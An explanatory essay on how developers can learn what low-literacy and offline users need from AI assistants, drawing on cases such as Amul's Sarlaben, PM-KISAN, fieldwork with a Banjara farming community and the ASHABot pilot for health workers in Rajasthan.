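# Finding out what ordinary users need from AI when they cannot state it themselves

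## Why people cannot always say what they need, and how a need becomes a behaviour target

A behaviour target is a statement, rule, example or score that specifies how an AI model should respond. Developers use these targets to train a model, to instruct it when it is in use, and to test it. Company staff and hired contractors write most of them. The people affected include farmers, patients and benefit claimants, many of whom have never used an AI model and would not know how to draft a rule for one. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people need or prefer by asking them, watching them or working with them. Researchers, companies and charities have tried several kinds of elicitation for AI, from long stays in farming villages to online votes on draft principles. The shared difficulty is turning a need that nobody has put into words into a target precise enough for a machine.

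In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in rural Gujarat, in western India, keeps two buffaloes. She can sign her name and read prices but not a page of text, and she shares a phone with her husband's family. One morning a buffalo stops eating, and she calls a voice assistant. It might well be Sarlaben, which the dairy cooperative Amul launched for its farmers. DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* describes a service that gives advice in Gujarati on cattle health, treatment and breeding, through an app or an ordinary call from a feature phone or landline.

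The same week, a ₹2,000 instalment (roughly 20 US dollars) does not reach the family's bank account. The money comes from PM-KISAN, the Indian government's income support for families with farmland. The scheme has its own chatbot, Kisan-eMitra, which takes spoken or typed questions in 11 languages. PIB's *23rd Instalment of PM-KISAN* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, lists the conditions for payment. The scheme's portal must hold the family's land record. The family must have linked its bank account to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and completed an electronic identity check called e-KYC. State officials, a central payments system and the banks then each handle the claim. A payment can fail at any of these points, and the family cannot tell from the village which one caused the problem.

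If someone had asked this woman before either call how the assistant should behave, she might have said that it should speak Gujarati and tell the truth. She would hardly have said that it should find out how long the buffalo has been off its feed before naming a medicine, because she is standing next to the buffalo and doesn't notice that her question leaves anything out. It would not occur to her to ask for an answer short enough to remember, since she has always relied on her memory. She might not think about the next person to pick up the phone finding her past questions. She would discover that she has no idea what to do next only when she heard "complete your e-KYC".

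Developers supply some of these rules themselves. *KrishokTech* (2026) presents a Bengali advisory system for crop farmers. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, the system asks which crop it is before answering. If the farmer's text and photograph point to different crops, it asks the farmer to confirm, and it drops any dosage that its source documents do not support. These are good rules, and its designers could derive them from published research on clarifying questions and fact-checking. A rule about who else uses the farmer's phone is much harder to work out without fieldwork.

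People can describe their needs in the same words and still need different things from an AI. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) reports on workshops held with women in Pakistan to design a chatbot about menstrual health. Some of the women owned a phone and others shared one, most often with their mothers. Some owners kept the password to themselves, while in other cases the whole family knew it. One woman guarded her phone against strangers but not relatives, and another, who shared a device, locked selected apps. "Respect my privacy" would fit all of these women but tell an engineer almost nothing about what to build. In other households, the person with the need never touches the device. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (2025) describes intermediated interaction, in which someone at ease with technology operates it for a person who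 cannot read, lacks the skill or cannot afford it. The developer's logs then contain the helper's words rather than those of the person with the need.

### How many people a written question misses

UNESCO, the UN's education agency, puts the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million in 2024. Two-thirds of them are women, and most live in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. The figure was still current in September 2026, when UNDP's *The words that change lives* used it. It is based on an undemanding definition of literacy. According to Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, UNESCO's statisticians count people as literate if they can read, understand and write a short, simple sentence about daily life. A person can meet that definition and still need help to use a written questionnaire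 or a text interface, and this is the sense of "low literacy" that matters for elicitation. *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2014), a review of two decades of design research, mostly from India, reports that many participants who passed the middle levels of a reading test could read only isolated words, and those with great effort. Most could read numbers of up to three digits.

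ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries, where only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Lack of coverage explains little of this, because about 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of a 3G network or better. Only 76 per cent uses the internet, so at least a fifth of the world's population has coverage but stays offline. Price and lack of skills are two of the reasons.

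Voice input makes it easier for some people to ask for what they need, but it does not remove every barrier. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which collects lessons from several farm advisory projects, found that WhatsApp drew in younger and more experienced users, while telephone lines were indispensable for reaching women farmers and the elderly. Even recording a spoken question put off first-time users. AI News remarked that the farmers likely to benefit first from Sarlaben, those already comfortable with smartphones and in Amul's digital system, may not be the ones who most lack information. This matters for behaviour targets because usage logs, the easiest evidence for a developer to get, come mainly from people who needed the least help to start using the service.

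### Four reasons a need goes unstated

Access alone would not let the woman with the buffalo write her requirements. At least four things can prevent it: her need may be tacit, she may have no experience of the technology, she may have adapted her wishes to what was available, or she may lack the standing to be asked or to object. These obstacles often occur together in one person, but they are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

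A tacit need shows in what a person does, but the person does not or cannot put it into words. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. Field studies of technology contain many such needs. Medhi Thies describes people who dial every number from scratch because they cannot manage the phone's contact list. In another experiment, non-literate participants did better at finding items on a phone with a plain list that ran over seven pages than with a menu four levels deep. A designer would probably have guessed the opposite, and a participant would be unlikely to ask in advance for fewer levels of hierarchy.

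More interviews will reveal little about needs like these. Somebody has to watch the person, or work alongside them, until the need becomes clear. Polanyi's face example includes a police finding that witnesses who could not describe a face could rebuild it from pictures of noses and mouths. People can recognise what they cannot describe, so an elicitor may learn more by showing them sample answers than by asking questions.

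Lack of experience is a simpler obstacle. Even an articulate person may be unable to say what she needs from a kind of tool she has never used. Someone who has always relied on a clerk for forms cannot say whether a machine should repeat each answer back to her. She could say after trying one, and pilots now make that possible. *FormBharo* (2026) reports on a voice agent that fills in a form over a phone call, on trial with low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers who are enrolling in a pregnancy and infant-care programme in rural Maharashtra. The remedy is to let people try a system before asking them about it, though introducing it takes some care. Medhi Thies found that novices often fear they will break the device, and blame themselves when it fails. In one study, women were too shy to hold a tablet's stylus until the researchers invited them to draw a rangoli, the floor pattern that many Indian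 households make at festivals. The same review also reports advice to explain a system through concrete examples and to avoid rating scales, which many low-literate people find abstract. The first assistant a person tries also shapes what she thinks an assistant is, so a developer that demonstrates only its own product will hear mostly about improvements to that product.

A person who lacks standing, by contrast, may know exactly what she needs and be able to say it, but nobody asks her, or nobody has to act on her answer. PIB counts 24,605 grievances on the PM-KISAN portal in the financial year 2024–25. In September 2024, a special drive cleared a backlog of pending self-registrations and brought more than three million farmers into the scheme. Even if every complaint on the portal that year had come from these farmers, fewer than one in a hundred of them would have complained there. Farmers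 can also complain elsewhere, including through a general government complaints system, so the share who complained anywhere was surely higher. But a developer who used the portal's complaints to measure what claimants need would have missed nearly the whole backlog.

Social standing also affects what people say to researchers. Medhi Thies describes a session in which the researchers sat on chairs in the middle of a circle and the village women sat on the ground around them. In another, a woman would not speak up to a voice-driven phone because she was in her in-laws' house and they were listening outside the door. Translators tended to summarise what participants said. Under such conditions, courtesy bias, the tendency to give the answer the questioner is thought to want, affects whatever people do say. Better technique, such as using a private room or a woman facilitator, helps a little,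 but it cannot give participants a part in making the decision or oblige an official to reply to them. Those are matters of rules and power, and a design team can offer them only if its employer or funder agrees.

### When people have learned to want less

Adaptive preferences are the most troubling of the four causes, because the person answers clearly and sincerely and there is still reason to doubt the answer. An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered or reshaped to fit what seemed available. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, gave the idea its modern form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the process happens without the person's awareness, unlike a deliberate decision to be content with what one has. He objected to utilitarianism because, if policies are judged by how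 far they satisfy people's wants, a policy that leads people to want less looks like a success.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, whose position was if anything worse. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, reported in *Women and Human Development* (2000) on women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think them unhealthy. Afterwards they were campaigning for water, electricity and a health visitor.

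The caller with the missing instalment has spent years being turned away by offices. When the assistant tells her to wait for the next payment date, she is satisfied because it was polite and she expected no more, so she gives it the highest score when asked. Watching her does not reveal what she needs, because her behaviour matches her words, and using the same assistant more only confirms her expectations. If developers train on her score, the model learns to treat callers like her as content to wait.

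The case for correcting such answers is that, taken at face value, they let past deprivation determine what people are given in future. Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, to which every person is entitled regardless of what she currently says she wants. Nussbaum tried to limit the paternalism by asking governments to secure only the opportunity, which each person may decline to use. For an assistant, this approach would support a target such as "tell every caller whose payment has failed how to appeal", even if no caller ever asked for this.

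One problem with diagnosing adapted preferences is deciding who should do it. "Minds of Their Own" (2002), an essay by the philosopher Uma Narayan, discusses women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil outside the home. The women recognised the costs and complained about them, but they also had good reasons to comply, including their standing and livelihood. Narayan saw their compliance as a bargain they knowingly made on bad terms, though an outsider could mistake it for an adapted preference. The buffalo keeper may be making a similar bargain. Perhaps she does not want to hear about appeals because the clerk she would appeal against also handles her ration card. A software company in another country is poorly placed to know this, and it would be worrying to let it decide which of her wishes are really hers. Everyone's preferences also adapt to circumstances, yet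 people tend to apply the label to the poor.

Nussbaum's example can support either side, because the women's demands changed after a programme designed to change them. The change alone cannot show whether the programme uncovered what they had wanted all along or persuaded them to want something new. Any elicitation that informs people before asking them has the same problem. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers what seems the most usable response, which is to treat the suspicion of an adapted preference as a reason to start a conversation with the person and to give her a real part in deciding the outcome. A design team following this approach would record the first answer, show the caller what callers elsewhere get, ask again, and keep both answers. The approach also suggests that a target is easier to defend if it adds an option the caller can ignore,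 since a wrong diagnosis then does limited damage, although longer calls cost money and an appeal can bring trouble. A target that withholds what she asked for, on the ground that she ought to want something else, needs far stronger evidence than an outsider will usually have.

### How a target reaches a model

Suppose fieldworkers have listened to enough calls about sick animals to write down one target: before suggesting a treatment, ask how long the animal has been ill and whether it is eating. The target has no effect until someone gets a model to follow it, which can be done in three main ways.

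Developers can write a need into a constitution, a list of principles used to train the model. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the method in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle from the list, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices in further training. On the matters the list covers, people mainly contribute by writing the principles.

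Preference data work the other way round, from examples to behaviour, so nobody has to state a rule. People see two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. For the buffalo, one answer might open with a question about feeding and the other with a list of medicines. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. They then adjust the main model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, whose 2022 paper on this method became the pattern for much later work, hired about 40 contractors to supply the examples and rankings, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that such training often merges differing judgments into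 a single preferred response or reward signal, so how much a minority's choices count depends on how the judgments are merged.

Instructions given at the time of use do not change the model's training. The operator places a text before each conversation, usually hidden from the caller, and the model reads it along with her question. An operator can add the rule about sick animals in an afternoon and correct it the next day. However, instructions control the model's behaviour less firmly than training does, because the model may fail to follow them in a long or confusing exchange, and another service built on the same model starts without them. Some developers therefore move the most important rules into ordinary software around the model. *KrishokTech* does this with its question about the missing crop, which comes before the system looks anything up.

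These routes require very different things of the woman in Gujarat. To write a principle, she would have to generalise from her own buffalo to all callers and all animals. Comparing two answers is easier, but she cannot read them, so she would have to listen and remember the first while the second plays. An operator's instruction requires nothing of her, so it is the quickest way to apply what fieldworkers have learned, but also the easiest to write without consulting anyone.

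### Four questions to ask of every case

Projects that try to derive targets from ordinary people differ in so many ways that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: who could take part, what the organisers asked or showed them, who turned the result into a target, and what the model then did.

Who takes part depends on practical matters such as language, phone ownership and whose permission a woman needs to attend, and accounts of AI training are often vague about who took part. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on or near the problem of representing diverse preferences in language models. Only 29 met their requirement of stating both what the model should do with disagreement and which actual population supplied the judgments. They also warn that a good match to a whole population can hide large errors about groups within it, so a model that matches a national sample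 with a few hundred farmers in it may still serve farmers badly.

What a project let people see or hear determines which of the four causes it could have overcome. An abstract questionnaire will miss tacit needs, and a demonstration will not address problems of standing. The step from people's words to a behaviour target deserves at least as much attention. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) reports that the developers of a voice agent for Telugu-speaking farmers found vernacular terms and natural conversation key to making it work. But somebody still has to define "natural" in a rule that an engineer can apply. If a caller says that the assistant should talk like her sister, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether she meant the accent, the patience or the frankness.

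The last question is the one that matters to her. Researchers can recruit well, ask good questions and translate the answers faithfully, and still produce a document that no developer uses. Even when developers use a target in training, the model's answers may barely change. To find out whether the target made a difference, someone has to compare the model's behaviour with and without it, preferably on the sort of calls the participants would make. For the missing ₹2,000, the useful measure is how many callers learned which step had failed and managed to put it right, not how many languages the system supports or how many calls were completed.

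## Fieldwork with a Banjara farming community in India

Ethnographic fieldwork means learning how people live and work by spending time with them, observing and talking. It suits needs that people cannot state, but it is slow, and few technology teams do much of it before deciding what to build. *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages* (Reitmaier, Raju and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that did. Researchers from three British universities and a Mumbai design studio visited a Banjara farming settlement in Maharashtra three times, and their work led to an app that finds photographs from spoken descriptions.

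The Banjaras were nomads until British colonial rule forced them to settle. About 30 million live in India today, roughly 6,000 of them in this settlement. At home they speak Gormati, which has no script of its own. Earlier ethnographies mention people writing it in regional scripts, but the team saw hardly anyone do this, and little writing of any kind apart from seed and pesticide packets. Most younger people can read Hindi and Marathi, but older people often cannot, and some of them don't speak those languages fluently either. A new 4G mast offered faster data than many cities have, yet most elders had no phone or shared a basic one.

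### Three visits

On the first visit, one researcher stayed with a family for five days, slept on their roof and walked out to the fields with them each morning. The team had no product in mind. The researcher watched people plough, weed and water, took photos and videos, and chatted mostly in Hindi, with the hosts translating into Gormati when someone looked confused. After the visit, the team thought speech technology might be useful there, provided it did not depend on writing. To keep the technical problem manageable, they decided to limit it to a few topics such as farming, where perhaps a hundred words would keep recurring, and to aim for 30 hours of recorded speech.

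Two researchers returned nearly three months later, again for five days. They ran workshops and compared a speech system to a small child, who picks up phrases by hearing them often and makes childish mistakes. They showed people photos of crops and tools and asked them to talk through the work involved. Older men and women spoke at much greater length than younger people. The team then trained four younger residents to keep collecting recordings with a storytelling app that held 30 photos, and paid each 4,000 rupees (about 50 US dollars). These four also helped older people record, so that they did not have to operate a phone themselves.

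The recordings came to 3 hours and 43 minutes. It was hard to keep contributors interested, and the researchers suspected that the task felt abstract to people who had never seen what their recordings were for. Contributors recorded 37 minutes of speech about millet but only nine seconds about a barrel, partly because they recorded more for the photos near the start of the set.

The team decided that people needed to see something working, and built a search tool from what they had. It never converts Gormati into words:

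1. A phone recogniser turns each recording into a string of phones, the individual sounds of speech. The team trained it on English, German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian, for which transcribed speech is plentiful.
2. Software cuts the string into runs of one, two and three sounds. It gives a run a high weight if it is frequent in that recording and rare in the others.
3. A ranker, which is a standard statistical classifier, learns from the recordings which weighted runs tend to go with which photo.
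4. A spoken query goes through the first two steps, and the ranker then orders the photos from the likeliest match to the least likely.

The Gormati word for millet is *bajri*, so the sounds at its start would turn up often in recordings about the millet photo and seldom elsewhere. The recogniser makes many errors. Booshanam, Chen and colleagues later tried it on Tamil in *Spoken Document Retrieval for an Unwritten Language* and found a 54 per cent mismatch between its transcriptions of the same words in different recordings. But a description lasting several seconds contains many runs of sounds, and only some of them have to match. Adding a photo requires a few new recordings and a quick retraining of the ranker, which the team did between two workshops on the third visit.

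### How the tool scored

On the third visit, four researchers tested the app with eight residents, four women and four men aged 20 to 50, none of whom had contributed recordings. A researcher showed each person a photo and asked them to speak a query that would bring it up. During the tests, visitors came in, the hosts brought tea, and a goat outside bleated to be fed. When the first participants grew tired, the team cut the test to 19 photos, aiming to drop those with less than two minutes of audio.

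For 73 of 99 usable queries, the right photo appeared among the first five results. Random guessing would have managed this about a quarter of the time even if the app had searched only the 19 tested photos, so the tool clearly worked, though leaving out most of the photos with little recorded material helped its score. The researchers chose a numerical test because they were worried about courtesy bias: participants might praise the app because they liked the visitors, but this would not affect whether it returned the right photo. However, the score only covers a task the researchers set, and no participant was searching for something they wanted to find.

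Booshanam and colleagues reached 87.9 per cent on the Gormati recordings with a newer method that compares stretches of sound directly. In this laboratory test, the queries were recordings from the original collection, and a query succeeded if any other recording about the same photo appeared in the first five results. We therefore cannot tell from the two percentages how much better the newer method would do in the village. Such custom work is still necessary despite general-purpose models, even for a language as widely spoken as Hindi. In *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), the best multilingual model ranked the right image first out of 3,701 for 13.6 per cent of descriptions when it searched with written transcripts. Searches using the speech itself did considerably worse.

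### Orality theory, and what the team gave up

Orality theory concerns how people organise and recall knowledge without writing. In its best-known statement, *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the American literary scholar Walter Ong argued that people who cannot look anything up must keep their knowledge in forms that are easy to remember. They repeat things, string events together in stories, and tie what they know to practical situations. Ong cites the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who showed villagers in Central Asia pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which was the odd one out. People who could not read tended to keep the log in the group, because the tools are no use without it. The anthropologist Jack Goody added that lists, tables and nested categories are products of writing. On this view, a menu with submenus organises information the way literate people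 do.

The theory led the Banjara team to reject three common features of speech interfaces. Telephone services for people with little schooling usually make callers choose from a spoken menu, which someone else has sorted into categories. Many voice systems listen for a keyword such as "cotton", and most turn speech into text before processing it. The team also had the app listen for ten seconds to allow longer descriptions.

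The researchers had also assumed that farmers needed help remembering when they had done things. On the second visit, they set up a voicemail box as a spoken diary, in which farmers could record what they did and later ask when they had done it. Workshop participants were not interested and reported no trouble remembering things. The researchers concluded that they were surprised because they had equated memory with calendars and written records.

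In the test, people described what was happening in the picture and never used a bare keyword. Some of the failures came from this. One person, shown a newly planted onion field, talked about replanting, and the app returned millet. The researchers had encouraged people to speak naturally and had avoided demonstrating keywords, so the results don't prove Ong's theory. Younger residents also successfully search YouTube with "Gor Banjara Song", in English letters. Critics have long objected that Ong makes oral cultures look inferior to literate ones. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, who studied the Vai people of Liberia in the 1970s, found that many supposed effects of literacy were really effects of schooling. The team's design only requires that people will describe things fluently if a machine lets them, not that the strong version of the theory is true.

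*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) criticises usage logs for leaving out non-users. The YouTube searches point to another weakness. A developer who had only the search logs would have concluded that these young people like to search by keyword, when they had learned what YouTube responds to.

### Uses that came up once people had tried it

At the second visit's workshops, people found it hard to imagine a use for speech technology outside farming. They did mention songs and religious ceremonies, but the team set singing aside as too difficult for the recogniser. On the third visit, eleven residents aged 18 to 68 joined workshops built around the working app, and their ideas became much more specific:

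- finding a song by speaking its first line or explaining what it is about;
- recording recipes and farming skills, such as keeping an ox-drawn plough straight, for their own community and others;
- seeing how other communities make fertiliser from cow manure or stock ponds with fish.

The researchers steered these conversations by asking people to imagine living in a Banjara community hundreds of kilometres away, or having a large collection of songs to search. The most useful prompt came by accident, when a researcher was looking for a song that participants had recorded, could not tell the thumbnails apart, and had to go through two phones to find it. The team then showed the app again, and the group worked out how they would ask for a song.

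Residents later contributed ten more videos, with 48 minutes of spoken annotations, through a WhatsApp group. The team was building a shared tablet on which people could find such videos by describing them. The tablet was unfinished when the study appeared, so the study cannot show whether people kept using this kind of search.

### Two other pieces of Indian fieldwork

The Banjara team let people try a tool it had built for them. Digital Futures Lab's *From Code to Consequence*, a research project on gender bias in Indian chatbots that ran from August 2023 to July 2024, had participants try chatbots based on large language models. Digital Futures Lab's *User Research Participant-led Prompting Experiments with LLM Chatbots* covers these sessions, in which participants directed the prompting, and *Gender Bias in LLMs User Research Toolkit*, by Stinger, Surana and colleagues, lists the activities.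 The participants came from Mumbai, Bangalore and Goa, did not speak English and had never used such a chatbot. They first asked whatever they liked and later worked from scenarios about stages of life. In another exercise, they predicted how the chatbot would handle a culturally specific question and then reflected on what it did. This seems a clever way to draw out expectations that participants would not have volunteered.

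Some participants were still very hesitant when given control, especially those with the least digital experience. Stinger and colleagues suggest that a diary study on people's own phones might give more natural results, though it could only do so for people who have their own phone and are willing to keep a diary.

Video Volunteers, an organisation that trains villagers to make videos about local problems, studied both newcomers and regular users. Its report, *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?* (Moola, 2026), draws on phone interviews of about 20 minutes with ten of its video makers and their mentors, and on a two-day workshop with 37 students at a residential college for young women in Telangana, many of them from tribal communities. The students filled in a questionnaire before the workshop, but counting their answers would have overstated how familiar they were with AI. Some claimed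 to know about AI and later confused it with Google or YouTube, and others repeated examples the facilitators had just given. Only a handful had heard of ChatGPT, and none had used it on her own.

Watching them use ChatGPT was more informative. At first they asked for essays and textbook definitions, as if they were taking an exam. By the second day, with some guidance, they were asking about diet, women's health, domestic violence law in Telangana, and scholarships for their own caste category and course.

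Surprisingly, most of Moola's video makers said in interviews that they preferred to type in Hindi, because they could edit the text and because voice input made mistakes with their dialects. An article carried by Magzter, by contrast, describes a "non-typing majority" among India's internet users, including a woman who buys seeds by talking to her phone in Marathi and has never typed a word. The video makers earn some or all of their living by writing scripts, so they would be a poor guide to what she needs. Even so, their preference for typing shows that "rural users want voice" is too crude to be a target.

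### From an observation to a behaviour target

In the Banjara project, the recordings served as the behaviour target. Each was an example of speech that the app should answer with a particular photo, and nobody had to rewrite it as a rule. A language model that words its own replies, such as a chatbot for health workers, needs more than such examples. The targets below are illustrations that none of the three projects adopted.

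The onion query might lead to the rule "If a caller describes a crop without naming it, say what you think it is and let the caller correct you before you give advice." The same observation could also support a rule that the assistant should teach callers the keywords other services expect. Choosing the first rule means deciding that the assistant should adapt to callers, and nothing in the recordings shows whether it should.

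Farmers in the settlement also called cotton prices on the internet "fake", because local buyers offered less. Some families took their cotton to a depot in town for a better price and paid for the transport themselves. A cautious target would have the assistant name the market and the date when it gives a crop price, and add that local buyers may pay less. A researcher who had noticed the trips to the depot might instead ask the assistant to help farmers compare the local and depot offers after costs, which would probably be more useful to them.

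Moola's video makers used ChatGPT to draft official letters and complaints, which villagers often pay a middleman to write. The interviews contain no case of a complaint that went wrong. A sensible rule such as "Before finishing a complaint, read it back in plain language and have the person confirm each fact" would therefore come from the person writing the rule, not from the interviews.

Moola's own judgement also shapes the findings before anyone writes a rule based on them. Moola describes ChatGPT as a private space where the young women could raise sensitive matters, but three to five of them shared each computer on the first day, and part of the second day was group work. Moola also concludes that voice access must not be an afterthought, though the interviewees used voice sparingly. Both conclusions may be right, but they rest more on Moola's wider view of rural India than on what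 happened in these sessions.

### Few people, seen by a few observers

The evidence covers very few people and depends heavily on who observed them. Eight people in one settlement tested the Banjara app, and Gormati can vary between settlements. Residents who spoke only Gormati talked to the researchers through a translator, often a member of the host family. A team that stayed with a different family might have designed a different app. Moola states that the Video Volunteers study is small and is not meant to generalise. A board member of the organisation paid for the study, and half of its evidence comes from the organisation's own network.

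Fieldwork finds needs that a questionnaire would miss, because whoever writes a questionnaire has to think of the need first. A survey about the spoken diary would probably have asked how often people wanted reminders. In the workshop, people could say that they remembered perfectly well, and their answer is more believable because it was unwelcome to the guests who had proposed the idea. ARMMAN, an Indian maternal health charity, found something similar when its staff interviewed women in Mumbai's slums about a pregnancy chatbot. Even highly educated women with good access to technology seldom looked for information online if their pregnancy was going smoothly and they had people they trusted to ask, so a form that recorded schooling and phone ownership would have wrongly identified them as likely users.

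This reply works for discovering needs, but not for judging how common they are. Older Banjara participants loved Gormati songs, while younger ones found Marathi and Ahirani songs more melodic, and walking through the fields will not show how many people in Maharashtra have each preference. That takes a survey, which is hard to carry out with women who have low literacy. How many people a developer needs to ask depends on the change being considered. Naming the market when quoting a cotton price has almost no downside, even if few farmers care. But it would be reckless, without asking many more people, to remove reminders from a farm assistant because participants in one workshop had no use for a diary.

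## Designing a chatbot with community health workers in Rajasthan

The Banjara team lived among farmers and listened closely, but it decided for itself what to build. Participatory design, in which future users share in the decisions, grew out of objections to designers making these decisions alone. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union feared that managers would use computers to plan and monitor its members' work, so it set up a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. The project at first treated written reports as its main product, but it soon counted the actions that local unions took because of it as its results. Norwegian unions later won agreements that gave them information and a say when employers introduced computer systems.

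The method most associated with the tradition, building mock-ups, came a decade later. From 1981 to 1985, Scandinavian researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed tools for laying out newspaper pages in the UTOPIA project. Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, two of the researchers, later wrote that typographers could do little with the diagrams and written specifications that system designers normally use. The team therefore built mock-ups out of plywood and paper, including a cardboard box labelled as a laser printer, when few people had seen one. A typographer could use the mock-ups to act out making up a page and notice what was missing.

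A mock-up helps when needs are tacit or users are inexperienced, but it doesn't give standing to people who lack it. In Scandinavia, unions gave workers that standing because employers had to negotiate with them.

A cardboard mock-up is less useful for a chatbot, because users react mostly to its replies. The nearest equivalent is a Wizard of Oz test, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Anand's *How a Chatbot Builds Women's Agency* mentions one that the maternal health charity ARMMAN ran in villages in Jharkhand. The team behind ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for health workers in Rajasthan, started with a working system instead.

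### Who was consulted about ASHABot, and when

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They are local women with a few weeks' training who visit homes, mostly to help with pregnancy, infant care, vaccination and contraception. Officially they are volunteers, but the government pays them by the task. Their supervisors, the auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months' training and a formal job. Microsoft Research and the non-profit Khushi Baby built ASHABot to answer ASHAs' questions in Hindi, by text or voice. It searches a set of approved documents, and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, writes the answer.

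The idea for the chatbot arose around a stakeholder meeting in late 2023, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. Khushi Baby's chief executive and his collaborators were already working on an AI test for anaemia and wondered whether language models could help ASHAs too. In this account, the idea came from the developers rather than the workers.

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed, beginning with the ASHAs' own questions. Khushi Baby collected 197 that they often asked and put them to the bot, which could then search only the government's training manual. It failed on 76, so the team added documents on those topics and repeated the exercise. In the pilot, from March to May 2024, staff and researchers stood in for the users, 19 of them as ASHAs and 10 as nurse-midwives. Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374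 questions and judged 273 of the answers accurate and complete, and nine wrong. They also found the bot's Hindi "too pure", so the team changed its translation software.

Twenty actual ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives then used the bot for three and a half months, without pay. The developers had already decided what the bot was for, which documents it would draw on and who would answer when it failed. After two months the researchers interviewed 18 of the ASHAs and 10 of the nurse-midwives, choosing only active users. They left out two ASHAs, who had never sent the bot a message. Interviews with those two would probably have been the most useful for learning what workers need from a chatbot.

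### What the workers asked, and what they kept back

The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages in 107 days, almost a third of them from one woman. The bot classed more than nine in ten as clinical questions, and these went well beyond pregnancy and childcare. Some women also asked whether child marriage should be allowed, or what a wife should do after a fight with her husband. But the log is a poor guide to the ASHAs' own concerns and needs, because they sent 59 per cent of the messages by tapping a follow-up question that the bot had suggested. A few also asked as many questions as they could because they thought someone was assessing them. The suggestions were still useful, since the ASHAs found it hard to think of such questions themselves and learned new terms from them.

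The interviews showed more clearly that ASHAs needed somewhere to ask simple questions. They avoided asking their supervisors and doctors because they had been scolded for not knowing the basics. One ASHA who had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a chaotic crowd asked the bot, which told her that each child could have the missed vaccine the following month. Another could not bring herself to ask a male doctor about vaginal discharge and itching.

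The ASHAs held some questions back from the bot too. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the service was writing the replies. Another avoided asking about domestic violence because a leaked record could harm the victim's family and lead to questions for the ASHA herself. Khushi Baby had monitored the ASHAs' use of its earlier apps. Ramjee and colleagues put much of this down to misunderstanding, but the fear had some basis. The researchers logged and analysed the questions, and when the bot could not answer a spoken question, it forwarded the recording itself to nurse-midwives, who may well recognise the voices of the women they supervise.

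### When the bot has no answer

If the bot finds nothing in its documents, the question goes through four steps:

1. The bot tells the ASHA that it does not know, and sends her question to several nurse-midwives.
2. They reply by text or voice, without seeing one another's answers.
3. Once at least three have written something relevant, GPT-4 merges the replies. If they conflict, it counts the versions and keeps the most common one. A tie sends the question to more nurse-midwives.
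4. The ASHA receives the merged answer. Doctors on the research team approve anything that is added to the bot's documents.

GPT-4 merges the replies according to written instructions, which are themselves a behaviour target. It must leave out minority views and any mention of conflict, so the ASHA cannot tell whether the replies were unanimous or split three to two. The vote applies only where replies contradict each other. In one worked example, four replies disagree about whether people with HIV receive a pension, and a fifth mentions free treatment up to 500,000 rupees. The model answer includes the free treatment because nobody contradicted it, even though only one person mentioned it.

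In practice, the procedure rarely produced an answer. The bot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives reached consensus on 19 of them. Those answers took more than 58 hours on average, by which time the ASHA had usually asked someone else. The bot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491.

The nurse-midwives had reasons to ignore the questions the chatbot sent them. Answering was unpaid, and some feared being judged for a wrong answer or for admitting they didn't know. Many questions also lacked the detail needed to answer them. One ASHA asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, which depends on the pregnancy, but the nurse-midwife had no way to ask about it. The chatbot thanked the nurse-midwives in the same words for every reply, even "I do not know". They wanted to learn whether their answers were right and see what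 their colleagues had said.

One nurse-midwife complained of "silly questions" from ASHAs with years of experience, the reaction the ASHAs were using the bot to avoid. The ASHAs tended to believe the bot over a supervisor, and one had reported a nurse-midwife to a doctor for giving a deworming drug too early in a pregnancy. The bot's welcome messages also named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA said that "whatever the government says is correct".

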